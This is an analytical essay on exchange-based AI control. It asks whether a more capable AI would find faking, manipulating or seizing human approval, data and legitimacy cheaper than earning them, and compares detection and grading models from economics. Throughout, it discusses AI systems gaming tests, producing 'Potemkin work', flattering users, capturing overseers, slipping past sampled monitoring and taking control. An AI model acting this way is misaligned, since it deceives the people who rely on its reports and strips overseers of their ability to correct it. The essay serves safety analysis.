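# Whether Counterfeiting Human Approval, Data and Legitimacy Becomes Cheaper Than Earning Them as AI Grows More Capable

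## How exchange is supposed to keep an AI responsive, and what "cheaper" means

Exchange-based control aims to keep an artificial intelligence (AI) responsive to people by making what it needs depend on serving them. In the more familiar approach, AI alignment, developers try to give a system the right goals. Under exchange, the system may have its own goals, but it responds to human wishes because people control something it needs. The main objection is that a sufficiently capable system will find it cheaper to fake what it needs, coax people into giving it, or seize it than to earn it. The strength of this objection depends on what counts as earning and which costs "cheaper" includes.

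The idea that exchange could keep an AI responsive is modeled on ordinary markets. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of coffee. Farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas supply it mostly out of self-interest, and none of them has to care about the drinker, because the drinker pays them. If drinkers switch to tea, the café has to follow them or lose income, and nobody needs to rewrite its purpose. An AI in the seller's position would likewise have to keep finding out what people want, whereas goals that a developer fixes in advance may be wrong from the start or become outdated.

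The online post *AI Alignment through Comparative Advantage* applies this to an artificial general intelligence that needs people to carry out some of its tasks. If doing those tasks itself would cost the system more than doing what people ask in return, it has a reason to discover human wants and satisfy them, since that gives it more to trade with. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, calls the wider hope "enduring mutualism", after the biologists' word for a relationship that benefits both partners, and finds versions of it among economists, heads of AI companies and legal scholars. (Mohseni's own verdict on it is negative.)

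People can also build the exchange on purpose. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) sketches an intermediary that contracts with an AI assistant company on behalf of thousands of users and pays it according to how much they benefit, whereas the present market rewards engagement and subscriptions. The paper acknowledges that benefit is expensive to measure. Because the intermediary pays based on a measurement, the company can score well on it without providing the benefit.

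### Three goods that people supply

A human-supplied good is something the AI needs that is meant to come only from people. The three that matter here are approval, data and legitimacy.

Approval includes a user's rating of an answer and their decision to use the AI again. Developers train the AI on these ratings so that it gives more of the kinds of answers people liked. Approval therefore keeps the AI in use and reinforces its current behaviour. It has to come from people because a rating is useful only if it reflects someone's own judgement.

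Data means records of what people say, do and choose, and of what happens to them. A medical AI, for instance, predicts better with records of how patients fared under a treatment. It cannot work out those outcomes by reasoning alone, because they happened to particular people, who can share the records or withhold them.

Legitimacy is an accepted right to make decisions that bind others. For example, a city might let an AI system assign places in public housing. Officials comply by carrying out its assignments, and a family that it turns down complies by filing an appeal instead of simply moving in. The system's right to decide comes from people because it consists partly in their accepting it. A ruler's need for that acceptance can change. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits, and no longer by its citizens' labour, would have little incentive to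 represent its citizens.

### Earning and the ways around it

Earning one of these goods means getting it by giving people the service they believe they are getting. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, presents the choice between earning and taking in its simplest form. A superintelligent AI can use zinc that humans own, and it can either pay the market price or steal the zinc.

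Seizing means taking the good, or the mechanism that issues it, without anyone's consent. For example, an AI that broke into the database of user ratings and wrote in its own scores would have seized approval. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the usual reason to expect this even from systems whose goals don't mention power. Power helps with most objectives, so a capable planner has an instrumental reason to gain and keep it.

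Counterfeiting means faking a good, such as human approval, or faking the service that earns it. Ten thousand ratings from invented users are fake approval. A coding assistant that rewrites the tests until a broken program passes has faked the service, and a real customer then approves it, believing that the program works.

Manipulation also works through a real person, but it gets the good by bypassing that person's judgement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding, and contrasts it with rational persuasion, which uses honest argument. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) provides a way to tell the two apart, since rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny.

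That leaves substitution, in which the AI stops needing the human-supplied good because something else replaces it. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model families of AI systems that share weights and infrastructure and so can all fail together. Humans can restore families that have served them well, so serving humans insures a family against such failures. "Autonomous restoration" is a family's capacity to recover without human help. A family with enough of it loses its reason to serve, even if it deceives nobody and steals nothing.

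Some cases do not fit neatly under one of these words, and the most common is flattery that the user enjoys. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic (inclined to affirm whatever the user had done) or not. Those who talked to the sycophantic version came away more convinced that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers about 9 percent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The version published in *Science* under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did.

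None of this requires a false statement, since "You did what is right for you" is hardly a factual claim. Whether the chatbot earned its high rating depends on what service the user thought they were getting. Someone who knowingly wants cheering up gets what they came for. But someone who wants advice about a quarrel gets something that resembles advice, and approves of it more readily than they would have approved of better advice. Socrates makes this complaint about rhetoric in Plato's *Gorgias*, where he classes it as a part of flattery and calls it "the ghost or counterfeit of a part of politics".

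Advertising is a harder case, because the person may know about it. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that OpenAI began piloting advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. It also describes an earlier experiment in which most of 23 models, when softly nudged, recommended a sponsored flight at roughly twice the price. A natural rule would treat a disclosed advertisement as fair dealing and a hidden one as manipulation. The 48 people surveyed for *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) leaned that way. Nearly two thirds found advertisements in chatbot answers unacceptable, and their comments suggested they would tolerate only clearly disclosed ones.

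The evidence does not support the rule very well. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let about 2,000 readers choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. When a search page ranked sponsored titles near the top, 22.4 percent of people picked one, barely above chance. When a chatbot was instructed to persuade, 61.2 percent did, and fewer than one in four of its users noticed any steering. Adding a warning and a "Sponsored" label removed the deception, but 55.5 percent still picked a sponsored title, so most of the influence remained.

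Another test is whether people would stand by the choice once they knew everything. Salvi and colleagues tried that too, by offering participants a dollar in place of the book both before and after revealing the scheme. In the persuasion conditions, the share who kept the book fell after the reveal by about five percentage points, from roughly a third. Most of those who had kept the book therefore stood by a choice that somebody else had steered. The chatbot may have found them a book they liked, or it may have made them like the book. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) develops the second possibility, arguing that if interaction with a system helps form people's preferences, then satisfying expressed preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects people from one that shapes what they come to want. This is a problem for exchange in particular, because an AI could keep pace with changing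 human goals by changing those goals itself. It seems best to count influence as manipulation when it works only because the person does not examine it, though the border is blurred.

A report can be accurate and still be written to please. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) discusses chatbot output that is "not being inaccurate" but still steers the reader. In one example, a user said ChatGPT had promoted a nutrition programme during a conversation about sushi. Suppose an AI writes up a project for a manager who likes good news, gets every figure right, and puts the delays in an appendix. If the manager asked for a list of achievements, the AI has earned the thanks, but if the manager asked how the project was going, it has counterfeited an assessment in a way that fact-checking won't detect.

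Synthetic training data, which a model generates for use in training, can be a counterfeit or a substitute depending on how it is used. Generated patient records are counterfeits when they are passed off as real. Generated arithmetic problems with answers that a program can verify deceive nobody, and they substitute for problems that people would otherwise have written. Simulated opinions, which a model extrapolates from what people said before, fall in between. They may replace a survey for a while, but they stay accurate only as long as people don't change, and the purpose of relying on people was to track how they change.

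### The cost comparison

Calling one of these routes cheaper for an AI means treating the AI as something that responds to costs. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) defends this by pointing out that economists study human incentives without knowing how the brain produces each choice. Here, an AI's "preferences" can mean either whatever training has reinforced or just a convenient summary of how it behaves. In both cases, something is a cost to the AI only if it counts against those preferences, so a fine does not deter a system that has no use for money. At present, the company behind the system often pays the fine, and the pressure reaches the model only if the company changes the training.

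The comparison itself comes from the economics of crime. The economist Gary Becker (1992), in *The Economic Way of Looking at Life*, his Nobel lecture, recalls driving to an examination at Columbia University in the 1960s, late, and having to choose between a car park and an illegal space on the street. He weighed the likelihood of a ticket and the size of the penalty against the price of the car park, and took the street. (He did not get a ticket.)

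Let E be the cost of earning a good and F the direct cost of getting the same good by a dishonest route. Let q be the detection chance, the probability that someone discovers the dishonest route in time to matter, and L the loss on detection, which is everything the AI then forfeits. Earning costs E. Faking costs F for certain and L with probability q, so on average it costs F + qL. Earning is therefore the cheaper route when

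E − F < q × L.

The left side is the saving from faking. Dividing both sides by L shows that the chance of detection, q, must exceed (E − F)/L for honesty to be the better choice. Multiplying q by L assumes that the agent is indifferent to risk. Becker notes that offenders who like risk respond more to a higher chance of conviction than to a harsher sentence. For them, qL would overstate how much rare, heavy penalties deter.

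An invented example, in arbitrary units, shows what capability does to the comparison.

| | E | F | q | L | Average cost of faking (F + qL) | Cheaper route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak system | 100 | 60 | 0.50 | 200 | 160 | Earning |
| Strong system, more closely watched | 20 | 5 | 0.10 | 200 | 25 | Earning |
| Strong system, less closely watched | 20 | 5 | 0.05 | 200 | 15 | Faking |

Faking is twelve times cheaper for the strong system than for the weak one, yet the detection chance needed to keep it honest has fallen from 40/200 = 0.20 to 15/200 = 0.075. Capability has also made honest service cheaper, so the saving from faking has shrunk from 40 to 15. If only faking had become cheaper, with E still at 100 and F at 5, the required chance would have risen to 0.475. Cheaper faking therefore does not by itself determine whether a system fakes. The strong system in the last row fakes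 because q is a tenth of the weak system's level, while the required chance fell by less than a factor of three.

Capability may also move q and L, in either direction. A more capable system is better at hiding what it has done, but its inspectors may have more capable systems too. As for L, Mohseni divides human leverage over an AI into the AI's dependence on what people supply and the costs they can impose on it. Substitution reduces that dependence, but a system with a large and growing trade has more trade to lose.

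The same inequality applies to seizing, though q, the chance of discovery, is often near 1 because people usually notice when their zinc is taken. Deterrence then depends on L, the loss the AI suffers once discovered. In Thompson's model, the AI trades only if it expects punishment, and people punish only if doing so leaves them better off than tolerating the theft, so a penalty that nobody would find worth imposing adds nothing to L.

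Raising L is not a safe remedy either, because inspectors also misjudge honest systems. If they wrongly condemn an honest system with probability r, earning costs E + rL on average, and the condition becomes E − F < (q − r) × L. Lo and Zhao work through a related case, with costs measured in lost replication. Genuine compliance costs a system 10 percent of its offspring, a display of compliance that always fools the inspectors costs 15 percent, escape from human control costs 20 percent, and the inspectors misjudge one in ten of the rest. Compliance then wins only if the penalty takes between about 12 and 56 percent of a condemned system's offspring. Below that range open selfishness does better, and above it the display does, because it carries no risk of a mistaken penalty. Compliance can win in this example because the display costs more than compliance does. If the display cost less than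 10 percent in their formula, no penalty would make compliance the better route.

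## The case that exchange undermines itself as capability grows

The case against exchange-based control is that faking or taking human-supplied goods becomes a better bargain for an AI as its capability grows. Exchange would then stop working on the systems that people most need to control. The argument has five steps:

1. An AI in an exchange needs the human-supplied good, or the effects of that good. It does not need the service that is supposed to earn it.
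2. People judge the service by its signs, and a system can produce the signs without the service.
3. Capability lowers the cost of producing signs faster than the cost of serving, because the physical world limits how cheap service can get, while signs only have to satisfy a judge.
4. The AI takes the cheaper route.
5. So exchange loses its hold as AI grows more capable, which is when people need it most.

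Suppose a city pays an AI system to inspect its bridges. The system sends out drones to measure corrosion and writes a report on each bridge, and the city renews the contract if the reports look thorough. A more capable system would still have to fly drones to every bridge to inspect them, but in a second it could invent a report convincing enough to get the contract renewed.

The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had already predicted that smarter-than-human systems would by default have incentives to manipulate and deceive their operators.

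### Wanting the reward without the work

Economists call a human version of this the principal-agent problem. A commentary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) gives the example of hiring someone to find you a house. The agent wants the fee, will never live in the house, and can lie about how many houses they looked at.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes AI systems with a similar motive. A fitness-seeking AI is motivated mainly by doing well in training and evaluation. For example, it may want a high reward for its current task, or want developers to keep deploying it. Current systems already behave somewhat like this when they write the expected test answers straight into a program or play down problems in their own work. A fitness-seeker works well only where it thinks someone might check. Redwood Research calls the resulting output "Potemkin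 work", after the fake villages, and says that much of its analysis is speculation about future systems.

Fitness-seekers, almost by definition, need the good and not the service, but other systems may differ. A medical AI that needs patient records to predict who will recover gains nothing by inventing them, because invented records would only mislead it. An AI that wanted the bridges to be safe would need the inspections. The first step of the argument is therefore strongest for approval, which matters to a system mainly because of what people do after giving it.

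Signs of a service are also easier to fake for some services than for others. If a customer asks for the factors of a large number, the system can't make a wrong answer look right, because anyone can check it by multiplying the factors. But the customer has to do the multiplication somewhere the system can't interfere. A coding system interferes with checking when it rewrites its own tests. In an example from *Reward Function Design*, the system replaces each test with a line that always returns "True".

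Making the reward impossible to forge does not close this gap, as a scheme in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) illustrates. Before building an AI, its developers generate secret number sequences as "cryptographic reward tokens". They then give the AI the final goal of receiving them. The AI can't make its own, because only the original sequences count, and the developers destroy the tokens if the AI tries to seize them. The first token gives the AI 99 percent of all the value it could ever get, the second gives it 99 percent of what remains, and so on. Bostrom argues that the AI will always cooperate if it believes that defecting carries at least a 2 percent risk of losing the next token and that cooperating carries a risk of less than 1 percent.

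On these figures, cooperating is worth slightly more to the AI than defecting. On a scale of 100, the first token is worth 99 and all the later ones together are worth 1. Cooperating is worth more than 0.99 × 99 = 98.01, even if no second token ever arrives. Assuming that an AI caught defecting gets nothing more, defecting is worth at most 0.98 × 100 = 98, even if it would bring in every later token. A long and risky plot to capture the whole supply is therefore not worth it to this AI.

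Although the AI can't counterfeit the tokens, it can still counterfeit the work it exchanges for them, because the developers have to decide when to hand one over. An operator who believes an invented bridge report will hand over a genuine token for it. Bostrom notes more generally that the scheme assumes people can tell whether the AI's results are in their interest.

People's poor judgement affects honest systems too. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) distinguishes two reasons people might stop intervening in what an AI does. They may have a clear view of its conduct and approve of it, which is earned trust, or the AI may have degraded their information or options, which is capture. Once people can't evaluate the AI's conduct at all, it can't earn trust in this sense, even if it has never deceived anyone. An honest bridge inspector whose reports nobody could assess would keep its contract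 for the same reasons as a dishonest one.

### Whether signs get cheaper faster than service

The cost of faking a service plausibly falls faster than the cost of providing it, but that alone does not determine which is the better choice, and it can shift the comparison only so far. Suppose a system can survey a bridge for 70 in arbitrary units, nearly all of it drone time, or invent a convincing report for 1. If discovery would cost it 1,000 in lost business, the real survey has the lower expected cost whenever the chance of detection is above 6.9 percent.

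After that, getting better at invention hardly matters, because faking can save at most the cost of the survey. Faking is worthwhile only if q × L (the detection chance times the loss on detection) is less than the saving. So as long as a survey costs 70, a 7 percent chance of detection is enough to deter even a system that can invent reports at no cost.

There is good reason to expect q to fall. Carlsmith, in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, argues that advanced AIs may use strategies that people could not have thought of, or could not recognise as harmful while the AI was using them. Overseers who check only a sample of an AI's actions can also miss the few that matter. If the AI needs just five bad actions to escape, and overseers examine one action in a thousand, it will get all five past them 99.5 percent of the time.

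But judges can improve too. The city could send an engineer to one bridge in ten, and if those visits reliably exposed invented figures, each invented report would have a 10 percent chance of being caught. To pass these checks without inspecting the bridges, the system would have to predict the corrosion correctly, and then the city would have most of what it paid for. The system would still miss unexpected cracks, and finding them is a large part of the reason for inspecting bridges. Formal models of checking address how far a weak judge can use such checks against a stronger system.

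Better judging may also work quickly on fitness-seekers. Redwood Research suggests that developers could redirect them with a small amount of carefully judged training, since they aim at whatever they expect someone to measure. An honest description of the new scoring rule might even be enough, if developers had not lied about such things before.

People will also set harder tasks. Once the system can easily inspect bridges, the city may ask it to plan thirty years of repairs. The old tricks won't produce a convincing plan, so faking gets harder. But doing the work properly gets harder too, probably by more, and no engineer can check today how the plan will turn out in 2056. Harder tasks therefore help exchange only when people can readily judge the results.

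Redwood Research contrasts research that makes AI more capable, where developers can run an experiment and see whether performance rises, with research on safety and strategy, where good work is much harder to recognise. Fitness-seekers could speed up capability research while giving developers false confidence about safety and strategy. If so, exchange would work least well where people would most want to rely on it.

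### Taking what people were going to pay

An AI that can seize a good does not have to fool anyone to get it. Bostrom gives the example of a charitable foundation set up by a billionaire. Whatever its goals turn out to be, the foundation has reason to obey the law and treat its staff acceptably, because the authorities could otherwise fine it or shut it down. These pressures depend on a balance of power, so legal or economic sanctions can't restrain an AI with a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead large enough for it to dominate the world.

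The economist Robin Hanson puts more faith in these pressures. According to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the same chapter, Hanson thinks it matters more that AIs live under our institutions than that they share our values, and that we trust our neighbours for the same reason. The comparison is fair as long as AIs, like our neighbours, are too weak to overpower the institutions that enforce the law.

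In Carlsmith's account, an AI goes "rogue" when its best option for doing so beats its best option for staying within bounds. "Rewarding cooperation" improves the option of staying within bounds, for instance by offering the AI resources or legal protections. But a sufficiently dominant AI could get the same things more effectively by disempowering people and taking control itself. Rewards therefore need to be combined with other safeguards, such as limits on what the AI can do or some success in shaping what it wants. Carlsmith also rejects deterring the AI with threats of punishment, both on moral grounds and because threats between powerful agents could end in terrible destruction.

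An AI with modest wants might still take control, because a reward that somebody else controls is uncertain. Many fitness-seekers would be easy to satisfy, and Redwood Research proposes that developers give them most of what they want for as long as they appear to cooperate. It calls the idea quite speculative and says it might extend the period of good behaviour, though not indefinitely. But if people rewarded an honest system 95 percent of the time, and taking control would secure the reward 99 percent of the time, a system that cared only about getting the reward would take control. Bostrom has the same worry about the tokens, since the operators might change their minds, raise the standard, or fail to notice that the AI had done its part.

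Greater capability could help with this problem. Carlsmith points out that if people really have bound themselves to pay, an AI that is good at working out the truth should be able to tell. Bostrom suggests that an AI with easily satisfied goals might behave well even if it could take over, because it may suspect that it is living in a computer simulation whose makers reward cooperation. That suspicion would keep up the AI's estimate of the chance of detection, but it would be an odd thing to rely on.

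Carlsmith expects human bargaining power to shrink as AIs become more powerful, and is most hopeful about offering rewards to early systems that are in no position to seize power. Work by these early systems could then help people build later ones that they have better reason to trust. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) expect a similar progression in developers' arguments that a system is safe. Developers can argue at first that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, then that control measures would prevent one, then that the system is trustworthy, and eventually that credible AI advisers vouch for it. The paper discusses arguments from incentives only in an appendix, not as one of these four categories.

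If exchange only has to work during an early stage, its later failure matters less. It fails "when people need it most" only if nothing else has replaced it by then.

### Honesty as part of the price

Another, simpler objection to the claim that an AI takes the easier route is that the AI might be honest. Plenty of people return a lost wallet when nobody is watching, and developers can try to train a similar disposition into an AI. Carlsmith notes that a dislike of lying can make a rogue option less attractive if it requires lies.

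The cost comparison can include this. Let h be the cost that dishonesty has for the AI by its own lights, whether or not anyone finds out. Earning is then the cheaper route when

E − F < q × L + h.

If a survey cost 70, a bridge inspector whose h was above 70 would survey the bridges even if nobody ever checked. This also requires less than full alignment, because the inspector would have to be honest but would not have to care about bridges. Exchange could supply the remaining motivation, as it does for an honest contractor who is in business for the money.

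The difficulty is where h comes from. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* criticises a plan for steering AI agents by reinforcement learning (training by reward). The paper predicts that the plan would produce an AI that cooperates while cooperation serves its own interest and turns against people when it does not, so its h would be zero. Developers may well do better, but if they reward a system according to signs, the training can reduce whatever honesty it has.

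Suppose that during training, fog keeps the drones away from some of the bridges. The judge gives an honest report, with the gap marked, 7 out of 10. A report with invented figures in the gap gets 10 if it fools the judge and 0 if it doesn't, so inventing scores better on average when it fools the judge more than 70 percent of the time. Training then reinforces invention, and h falls a little with each round. Honesty therefore doesn't remove the need for checking, though it may let people do more of the checking early, while the system is still weak enough for them to catch its inventions.

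Catching some of the lies may not be enough either. Redwood Research warns that training against observed misbehaviour may favour systems that still cheat but look well behaved on inspection. Its suggested remedies include giving the system a more stable character and improving oversight for at least part of training. Another is "inoculation prompting", in which developers explicitly tell the system to exploit the scoring during training, so that exploiting it doesn't conflict with following instructions. Redwood Research considers this promising, but less applicable to new training methods.

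Good intentions cannot replace honesty in an AI. Clark considers one that sincerely aims at human welfare. It has no reason to get rid of humanity, but it may have reason to manage the few people who can overrule it, since they sometimes intervene because of legal liability or political pressure. Suppose that capturing these overseers would let the AI achieve 1 percent more of its goal. On assumptions mostly chosen to favour deterrence, the harm to the overseers outweighs the gain only if they make up at least 1 percent of the people whose welfare counts. For a system serving 50 million people, that is at least half a million overseers.

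The result depends on the AI seeing no value in being corrected. An AI that expects its overseers to catch its mistakes loses that check by capturing them, however few they are. The calculation also changes if living under captured overseers makes everyone worse off, because the harm then grows with the population.

### Which steps the conclusion needs

The conclusion doesn't require faking signs of service to get easier faster than providing the service. Even if faking always saved the same amount of effort, it would become the AI's better option once judges' ability to detect fakes fell far enough behind its ability to make them. The argument also doesn't depend on signs when the AI can take the good and nobody can make it give anything in return.

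An AI would fake or seize what humans offer only if it wanted that good independently of the service it gives in return, and chose whichever way of getting it took the least effort. If a system wanted the bridges to be safe for their own sake, or if its aversion to dishonesty outweighed the effort of running a survey, easier fakes would not tempt it. But then its motives would be producing much of the cooperation that exchange was supposed to produce.

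For an AI without such motives, the conclusion also requires that q × L fall below the saving from faking, a condition the five steps leave out. Greater capability can raise or lower q and L, so experiments are needed to determine whether more capable systems cheat more.

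## The case that checking keeps counterfeits expensive

Some researchers expect that people will be able to catch faking often enough to deter it, because checking work usually takes less time and skill than producing it. If they are right, a judge can remain useful even when the system being judged is much better at the work.

### Where checking is easier than producing

Factoring is an extreme case of an answer being easier to check than to find. According to Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, checking proposed factors takes a split second even when they are two 1,000-digit primes that are practically impossible to find. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives more everyday examples, such as sudoku, which takes a long time to solve because the solver has to try many candidates, though a finished grid is trivial to check.

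*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that anyone who can check answers can also produce them by proposing candidates and testing each one, so producing answers is harder than checking them because of the effort of searching. The "P versus NP" question in computer science is whether some clever method could always avoid that search. Most computer scientists believe that none could.

Memory has a similar gap. People find it easier to pick a name from a list than to remember it unprompted, and *The Future of Facts* (2026) discusses the same pattern in language models. It also notes that a model can rate a stronger model's output above its own even when it can't match it. This is encouraging for exchange, which depends on weaker judges recognising better work.

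*Hard2Verify* (2025) compared the two abilities on difficult mathematics by having three AI models grade the individual steps of their own solutions. A model's grades agreed with those of human experts more often than its steps were correct. But a grader that passed every step would agree with the experts on all the correct steps, so the result shows only that the models flagged more incorrect steps than correct ones.

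Much of ordinary life also depends on work being easier to check than to do. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, a post defending OpenAI's research strategy, observes that employers spend far less effort judging employees' work than the employees spend doing it. It also gives the example of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, where a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet separate committees agree on whether to accept it 77 percent of the time. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5 percent of the time, so the reviews carry some information, but less than the 77 percent figure suggests. The committees could also agree and both be wrong, because a polished paper with a hidden error could fool them both.

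The same post lists exceptions. It is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a squiggle is really yours. Nutritional supplements often lack the benefits or ingredients they claim, because testing them takes laboratory equipment and most buyers can only judge them by how they feel after taking them. Similarly, a patient can tell at once whether a chatbot's advice was clear and reassuring, but may never learn whether a different treatment would have worked better. Effects that take decades to appear, like those of the thirty-year repair plan, come too late to affect the system's reward.

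In such cases the judge has only a rough sense of quality. *Rubric Curriculum RL* concludes that selecting answers this way raises their expected quality but doesn't guarantee a correct one. The online essay *can we safely automate alignment research* argues that even within safety research, conceptual work may be harder to judge than experiments, because having people think about it is a comparatively weak test.

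### Answers made to pass the check

An easy check deters faking only if a fake is unlikely to pass it. A factorisation is easy to check, and a wrong one can't pass. Customer satisfaction is also easy to check, but a customer can be satisfied with a bad financial plan. Deterrence therefore depends on how hard it is to make something bad that passes, which may have little to do with how hard it is to do the job properly.

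A commenter in the discussion *A minimal viable product for alignment* objects to plans to hand safety research over to AI, because optimising for research that looks promising to a human reviewer also rewards research that fools the reviewer. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* concedes that work designed to mislead may be much harder to evaluate than honest work. Its example is an AI that plants a backdoor (a hidden weakness) in a new model just by controlling the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who didn't know this was possible could read the training code and miss the flaw. Reviewers may also have to judge suspicious code without running it, in case it attacks the computer. Rewriting the program from scratch could then be easier than finding what is wrong with it.

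The post proposes giving reviewers AI help of their own. If checking is easier than producing, a person with an AI assistant should have an advantage over a similarly capable AI that produces the work. That advantage only has to last long enough to supervise systems that can do useful safety research. Leike's *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* also claims that evaluation is easier than generation in academic research, including alignment research.

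People can sometimes redesign a task to make it easier to check. An audience member at Leike's talk mentioned secret signing keys, which are very hard to generate but which everyone can verify. A digital signature is therefore harder to forge than to check, the reverse of a handwritten one. Similarly, a customer can refuse a program whose workings nobody can follow and ask for a simpler one, or for one that comes with a proof. The customer then gives up some good programs that are hard to check. Nobody has an equivalent of the proof for advice about a quarrel or a career.

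### Choosing what to reward

Evaluators who can't see how a result was produced may still be able to make honest work the easiest way to score well. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) work out when this is possible. In their model, an agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several activities, some valuable and some not. Each activity raises some features, such as test scores, by known amounts. The evaluator sees only these features, not the effort, and the agent cares only about its final score.

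Their main example is a classroom. A teacher grades students on a test and on homework. Studying raises both marks, cheating raises only the test mark, and copying answers from the internet raises only the homework mark. Suppose that an hour of study adds 2 points to each mark, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test, and an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework. (Kleinberg and Raghavan also allow for diminishing returns, which don't affect whether a suitable grading scheme exists.)

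Cheating is the quickest way to raise the test mark, and copying is the quickest way to raise the homework mark. But a student who gives up an hour of study has to replace its effect on both. That takes 2/3 of an hour of cheating and 2/3 of an hour of copying, or 80 minutes in total. Studying is therefore the more efficient way to raise the two marks together, and the teacher can make it the best choice by balancing them. If the test counts for a share w of the final grade, an hour of each activity adds:

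- studying: 2w + 2(1 − w) = 2
- cheating: 3w
- copying: 3(1 − w)

Studying is the best strategy whenever the test counts for between one third and two thirds of the grade. If the test counted for 80 percent, an hour of cheating would be worth 2.4 points and students would cheat.

For any numbers, the teacher can induce students to spend all their time studying if and only if

(study's effect on the test ÷ cheating's effect on it) + (study's effect on the homework ÷ copying's effect on it) ≥ 1.

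In the example, the sum is 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, the sum would be 0.8. A student could then replace an hour of study with 48 minutes of dishonesty and use the other 12 to raise the marks further. No grading scheme can prevent this as long as better marks never lower the final grade. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove this for any number of activities and features. They also show that if any such scheme can induce the desired effort, a weighted sum of the features can too.

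The teacher in this example never catches anyone. The student studies because that is the easier way to get the grade, so E, the cost of earning, is below F, the cost of faking, and the right side of the inequality could be zero. The condition also doesn't depend on the student's budget. A student who became ten times faster at everything would still study. Greater capability causes trouble only if it helps with cheating more than with studying, which is what the objection to exchange predicts.

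Adding more features gives some protection against this. If each of n features needs a separate trick and real work raises all of them equally, each trick must be more than n times as productive as real work before cheating becomes the better choice. With ten features, a student would still do better to study than to use tricks that were each nine times as productive.

But the protection disappears if one trick works on every feature. Suppose a student found one way to cheat that added 3 points to both marks. Forty minutes of cheating would replace an hour of study, whatever the weights. This seems a serious possibility for AI, because a system that can invent a bridge report can probably invent matching photographs and drone logs with little extra effort. Asking for all three therefore adds less protection than it appears to. A sensor that the city controls or a visit from an engineer would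 add more.

The evaluator also has to know how much each activity affects each feature. Kleinberg and Raghavan call this an important assumption, and a more capable AI could break it by finding a trick that isn't on the evaluator's list. They also argue that keeping the scoring rule secret isn't a robust defence, because people can learn about a rule by watching its decisions. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the approach to agents who don't fully understand the rule and who want a reasonably high probability of passing rather than the highest score. That goal is closer to the situation of an AI whose contract is either renewed or cancelled.

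### Setting the pass mark when results can be faked

Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, study pass-or-fail tests of this kind. One of their examples is a car manufacturer that uses a "defeat device" to make its cars look cleaner during emissions tests. The manufacturer knows the rules of the test and can secretly falsify its inputs, at a cost that rises with how much it falsifies. That cost may include expected fines and damage to its reputation, so it can cover both F and q × L. Perez-Richet and Skreta ask which test serves the regulator best.

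The paper's answer is to set the pass mark above the real standard. An example using the values from the paper's illustrations shows why. Each car has a score for how far its emissions are below the legal limit, so a car with a score of 0 or more is legal. Scores are spread evenly between −3 and 2. Approval is worth 1 to the manufacturer, and making a car's score look higher by some gap costs k × gap/(1 + gap), where k measures how expensive falsification is.

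Suppose first that k = 2 and the regulator approves only cars that appear to score at least 1. A car with a true score of 0, the legal limit, can reach the pass mark at a cost of 2 × 1/2 = 1, which is what approval is worth. A car that scores below 0 would need a bigger lie costing more than 1, so its manufacturer doesn't attempt it. A legal car that scores 0.5 can reach the pass mark for 0.67, so its manufacturer falsifies the result. The regulator therefore approves every legal car and rejects every illegal one, even though many of the results are false. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this "productive falsification". Manufacturers of legal cars bear the expense, which in some cases consumes more than half of what they would gain if the regulator knew the truth.

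As falsification gets cheaper, the regulator has to make worse compromises. Applying their formulas to these values gives:

| Cost of falsification (k) | Best pass mark | Legal cars approved | Cars just short of legal approved | Cars one unit short approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.3 | 2 | 100% | 13% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 2 | 80% | 13% | 5% |
| 0 | No useful test | 0% | 0% | 0% |

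At k = 1.3, even the highest possible pass mark is too low to prevent faking, because the maker of a car just short of legal can fake a perfect score for 0.87. The best test therefore approves such a car 13 percent of the time without any faking, so that faking would gain the maker only 0.87. At k = 1, the regulator also has to reject a fifth of the legal cars, because guaranteeing approval for a perfect score would tempt the makers of very dirty cars to fake one. When faking is free, the results carry no information. The regulator then rejects every car, because the average car is illegal.

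This supports the objection to exchange in the extreme case where an AI could fake at no cost and with no risk, since no pass mark would then help. It also shows that tests can work well when faking still carries some cost or risk. At k = 2 the regulator makes no mistakes, even though it doesn't prevent falsification or identify any false results.

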